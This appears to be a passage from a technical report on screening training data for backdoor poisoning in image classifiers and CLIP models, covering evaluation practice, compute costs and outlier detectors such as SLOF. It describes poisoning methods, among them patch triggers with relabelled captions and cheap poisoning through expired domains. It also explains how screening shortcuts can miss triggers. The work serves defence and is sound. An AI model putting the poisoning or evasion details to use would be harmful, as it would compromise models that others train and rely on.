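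The test would also cover **several poisoning rates and random seeds**. The lowest rate should be close to the point where the attack stops working, because precision is worst there. At the highest rate, poisoned images should make up about half of the target class, a level at which clustering and spectral signatures can fail. Changing the seed should change the network's starting weights and the choice of poisoned images. The *SAGE* tests, for instance, average over 20 poisoned datasets for each attack.

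The attacks should include diffuse and clean-label triggers as well as patches. Each attack has to work without a defence before a defence can get credit for stopping it. In Abad and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time without any defence, partly because a whole class is only about 0.1% of the dataset. The test should also include easy attacks, because a defence that stops a difficult attack can fail on a simple one. An adaptive attacker should also try to evade the detector.

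Researchers should report results for each attack separately. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on Tiny ImageNet, confusion training had the highest average detection rate of the existing methods, but it detected none of the images poisoned by the BAAT attack.

Finally, the researchers should **fix the threshold in advance**, using clean data or a stated rule, and give every detector the same amount of tuning. Choosing the threshold after seeing which samples are poisoned uses information that a defender lacks. They should then report the resulting false positive rate. AGPD wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images on average in its developers' tests, but 33.43% in Yang and colleagues' test with the Adap-Blend attack. The higher rate would mean about 33,000 false flags in the dataset of 100,000 images.

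## What screening costs on a large dataset

Researchers have tested most of these methods on small datasets. The largest training set in the Cognitive Distillation experiments, for example, was a subset of ImageNet with 100,000 images, about a thirteenth of the full 1.28 million. Whether a method is practical on a full-size dataset depends mainly on how many times the network has to process each image. For SpRAy and similar methods, it also depends on how many pairs of maps there are to compare.

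### The work each image needs

A forward pass computes the network's output for an image, and a backward pass computes derivatives of that output. If a backward pass to the pixels takes about as long as a forward pass, the number of passes is a rough measure of how long a method takes to run.

A measured running time can turn these counts into hours. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cognitive Distillation took 11.2 hours to run on 2.3 million images using four Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs). With 100 steps per image and two passes per step, that is 460 million passes, or about 11,400 a second. The table applies this speed to ImageNet, assuming the same network (ResNet-50) and image size.

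| Method | Passes per image | Passes for ImageNet | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1 | 1.28 million | 2 minutes |
| Gradient saliency | 2 | 2.56 million | 4 minutes |
| Cognitive Distillation | 200 | 256 million | 6 hours |
| SentiNet, one region | 200 | 256 million | 6 hours |
| SentiNet, three regions | 600 | 768 million | 19 hours |
| Occlusion, 729 positions | 729 | 933 million | 23 hours |

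SentiNet runs each of its 100 clean images through the model twice per region and tests up to three regions. The table leaves out the passes SentiNet needs to find those regions.

The times for the two fastest methods are too low because they leave out the time needed to load every image. In tests by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, detectors that process each of the 2.3 million images once took about 15 minutes, although the passes alone should have taken less than four. Cognitive Distillation therefore took about 45 times as long as the fastest detectors, not 200 times.

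Even the slowest method in the table takes less than a day for ImageNet on this hardware. Training a network often takes more compute than screening its data. A training step needs roughly three passes per image because it also computes derivatives for the weights. Huang and colleagues trained their Cognitive Distillation models for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, or about 180 passes per image, and for 200 epochs on the ImageNet subset, or about 600. Learning the masks takes slightly more compute than training does on CIFAR-10, but only a third as much on the ImageNet subset.

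Steps outside the network can take up most of the screening time. Chou and colleagues estimate that SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds per image with an older GPU, a Tesla K80. Two of those seconds go to selective search, which does not run on the GPU. At that speed, one machine would take 37 days to screen ImageNet. The estimate also allows only 0.1 seconds for all the pasted images, which assumes that a large batch takes no longer than a small one. That is plausible when a deployed model receives an occasional image, but a GPU screening a whole dataset has no idle capacity for larger batches.

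A screener could greatly reduce the computation in the paste test by trying each region on ten clean images first, and running the other 190 only if at least one prediction changes. Most harmless regions would then need only ten passes. If a trigger changes 70% of predictions, the chance that it changes none of the first ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The screener is more likely to miss a trigger that works on a single source class, because the ten images may not include that class.

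### Comparing the maps

SpRAy needs only one map per image, but it then compares the maps with each other. A class of 1,300 images has 1,300 × 1,299 / 2 = 844,350 pairs, so comparing maps within each class takes about 844 million comparisons for a thousand such classes. Comparing every ImageNet image with every other would take about 820 billion.

Storage is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Comparing two maps of 28×28 cells takes 784 multiplications, so a GPU that performs ten trillion multiplications a second could in theory compare all 820 billion pairs in about a minute. If the maps were 224×224 pixels, it would take 70 minutes. At four bytes per number, the distances would fill 3.3 terabytes, compared with 3.4 megabytes for a single class. The full-size maps would take up another 257 gigabytes, or 4 gigabytes if shrunk to 28×28.

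A sparse neighbour graph avoids storing the distances. The program compares the maps in blocks and keeps only the closest neighbours of each one. With ten neighbours per map, that leaves 12.8 million links, which fit in about 100 megabytes. Finding the eigenvectors also takes less computation, because the program can skip pairs without a link. The program still has to compare every pair of maps to be sure of finding the closest neighbours. Approximate search methods skip most comparisons but may overlook some neighbours.

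Each of these shortcuts can hide a trigger. Shrinking a map adds up the relevance in each block, so positive and negative values can cancel. If four trigger pixels have relevance 5, −4, 5 and −4, their block has a value of only 2. Adding up absolute values would prevent the cancellation, but the noise would add up too.

Screening each class separately can miss a trigger that the attacker has spread over many classes. Suppose ten images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have the same sticker. The dataset then contains 10,000 images with the sticker, but they make up less than 1% of each class, which may be too few to form a cluster. Natural artefacts can also appear in several classes. Anders and colleagues found that one of the watermarks on the pictures of cartons appears in other classes too, so deleting the carton cluster would not remove it from the dataset.

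A defender could look for such patterns by comparing the clusters' average maps across classes. With 32 clusters per class, there would be 32,000 average maps and about 512 million pairs to compare, fewer than the comparisons within classes. This would catch the watermark, but it would catch the stickers only if they formed a cluster in at least some classes.

### Costs outside the detector

Training the screening network can take far more GPU time than running the detector. For the 2.3 million images, training took Huang, Erfani and colleagues about 100 GPU-hours, while their fastest detectors took about one. Cognitive Distillation took about 45 GPU-hours, assuming it kept all four GPUs busy.

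If the defender screens with a small network, as Qi and colleagues suggest, the only extra computation is for that network and the detector, because the defender would have to train the final model anyway. If the screen finds nothing and the defender trusts the result, the screening model itself may be usable. But repeating the screen with five random seeds means training five screening models.

The trusted clean set grows with the number of classes. At 30 images per class, the number Yang and colleagues used, ImageNet would need 30,000 images. If finding and checking each one took 30 seconds, the set would take 250 hours of work. Qi and colleagues mention a less laborious option, extracting a clean subset from the suspect data automatically, but any poisoned images left in that subset would be treated as clean.

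Reviewing the flags also takes people's time. A false positive rate of 5% on ImageNet would produce about 64,000 false flags, which would take about 89 hours to review at five seconds each. With SpRAy, the reviewer looks at clusters instead of individual flags. Checking 32 clusters in each of the 20 highest-ranked classes means reviewing 640 clusters, but leaves the other 980 classes unchecked.

Faster hardware does not reduce this human work, and for a defender with a few GPUs, the work may well cost more than the computing.

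### Screening image–caption pairs from the web

Some datasets have no classes, so the screening can't be split up by class. CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), for example, uses millions of images and captions collected from the web to train an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. Dataset curators often distribute only a list of links, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the images on it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of such a dataset could cost as little as $10.

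The detectors were tested on CC3M, a collection of image–caption pairs, of which 2.3 million were still available. One attack added a 16×16 patch to 0.01% of the images, about 230, and changed their captions to phrases such as "a photo of a banana". A model trained on this data classified every test image with the patch as a banana.

The best detectors in these tests do not use attribution. They look for images whose embeddings are far from those of other images and captions. One of them, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), gives image q the score

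SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ d(q) / d(o)

where o runs over the k nearest neighbours of q, and d is the distance from a point to its own k-th nearest neighbour. If d is 0.9 for a poisoned image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the image scores 3. A clean image in an evenly spread group scores about 1.

The researchers compared each image with a random batch of 2,048 image–caption pairs, which takes about 1,100 times less work than comparing it with every pair in the dataset. The small batch also helps detection because, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, it usually contains no other poisoned image, so a poisoned image has no close neighbours. When the researchers raised the rate to 10%, SLOF's AUROC fell to 0.63 with 16 neighbours but returned to almost 1 with 256.

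The table shows running times on four A100s and AUROCs averaged over ten attacks. The running times exclude training CLIP. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the examples with the lowest loss early in training.

| Method | Time | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOF | 0.2 hours | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 0.2 hours | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 4.1 hours | 0.54 | 0.45 |
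| Cognitive Distillation | 11.2 hours | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The slower methods did worse. The researchers also gave Cognitive Distillation an advantage by reversing its rule after finding that poisoned images had larger masks than clean ones. But for the patch trigger on the transformer, the reversed rule had an AUROC of 0.08, so poisoned images usually had smaller masks in that test. A defender who didn't know which images were poisoned could not have known which rule to use.

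SLOF was weaker against clean-label poisoning, in which the patch appears only on images whose captions already mention bananas. To catch 95% of the poisoned images on ResNet-50, it had to flag 11.2% of the clean ones, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary patch attack. Even the 0.25% rate means flagging nearly 6,000 clean images along with about 220 poisoned ones.

The researchers scored the pairs with a close relative of SLOF, deleted the highest-scoring 10% without reviewing them, and retrained the model. Attack success fell below 1% in seven of nine attacks, and to 9.6% and 15.0% in the other two. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most one percentage point. Deleting 230,000 pairs did little harm partly because many web images are useless for training, such as placeholders for images that are no longer available. A hospital with a few thousand labelled scans could not discard a tenth of them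 so easily.

The running time should grow in proportion to the dataset, because screening compares each image with a fixed-size batch. At the measured speed, a billion pairs would take about four and a half days on the same four GPUs, whereas Cognitive Distillation would take about 200 days. Huang, Erfani and colleagues also tested on CC12M, a larger collection for which pretraining took about 400 GPU-hours. SLOF's AUROC stayed at or above 0.99 for the patch attack but fell from 0.97 to 0.90 for the clean-label attack.

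### A cheap score first, a map second

A defender can combine the two approaches by scoring every image with a fast detector and computing attribution maps only for the highest-scoring ones. Suppose an activation-based detector flags 1% of ImageNet, or 12,800 images. Scoring the whole dataset takes 1.28 million passes, and learning masks for the flagged images takes another 2.56 million. The total is about 1.5% of the passes needed to learn masks for every image.

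The shortlist also makes it practical to compare maps across classes. Its 12,800 maps form only about 82 million pairs, so a program could look for a sticker that appears on a few images in each of hundreds of classes.

The second stage cannot recover an image that the first stage misses. If the first catches 90% of the poisoned images and the second confirms 95% of those, the screen finds 85.5%. This matters most for clean-label triggers, which activation-based scores may miss. In the CLIP tests with the transformer, a shortlist that included 95% of the clean-label poison would also have included about 79% of the clean images, although that attack succeeded only 19% of the time. A defender could make the shortlist longer and add a random sample of the remaining images, which might reveal a common trigger that the first stage misses.

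The variance-based defence, a version of this idea, computes gradient saliency for only 20 suspicious images per class. It had mixed results on two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

The closest test on web data is a case study by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, who ranked the original CC3M images by outlier score and looked through the top of the list by hand. They found 798 similar images with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They then searched for a mask and a pattern that would make the model match other images to that caption. This search produces a picture of the suspected trigger, so it serves a similar purpose to an attribution map of the flagged images.

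When the researchers pasted the pattern onto ImageNet photographs, the model matched 92.4% of them to the birthday-cake caption. A pattern recovered from a publicly released model trained on CC12M worked 98.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that the dataset contains an unintentional backdoor. As a check, they ran the same search for "a photo of great white shark", and the two resulting patterns worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. However, the shark search started from random values, while the cake search started from one of the birthday-cake images, which may explain part of the difference.
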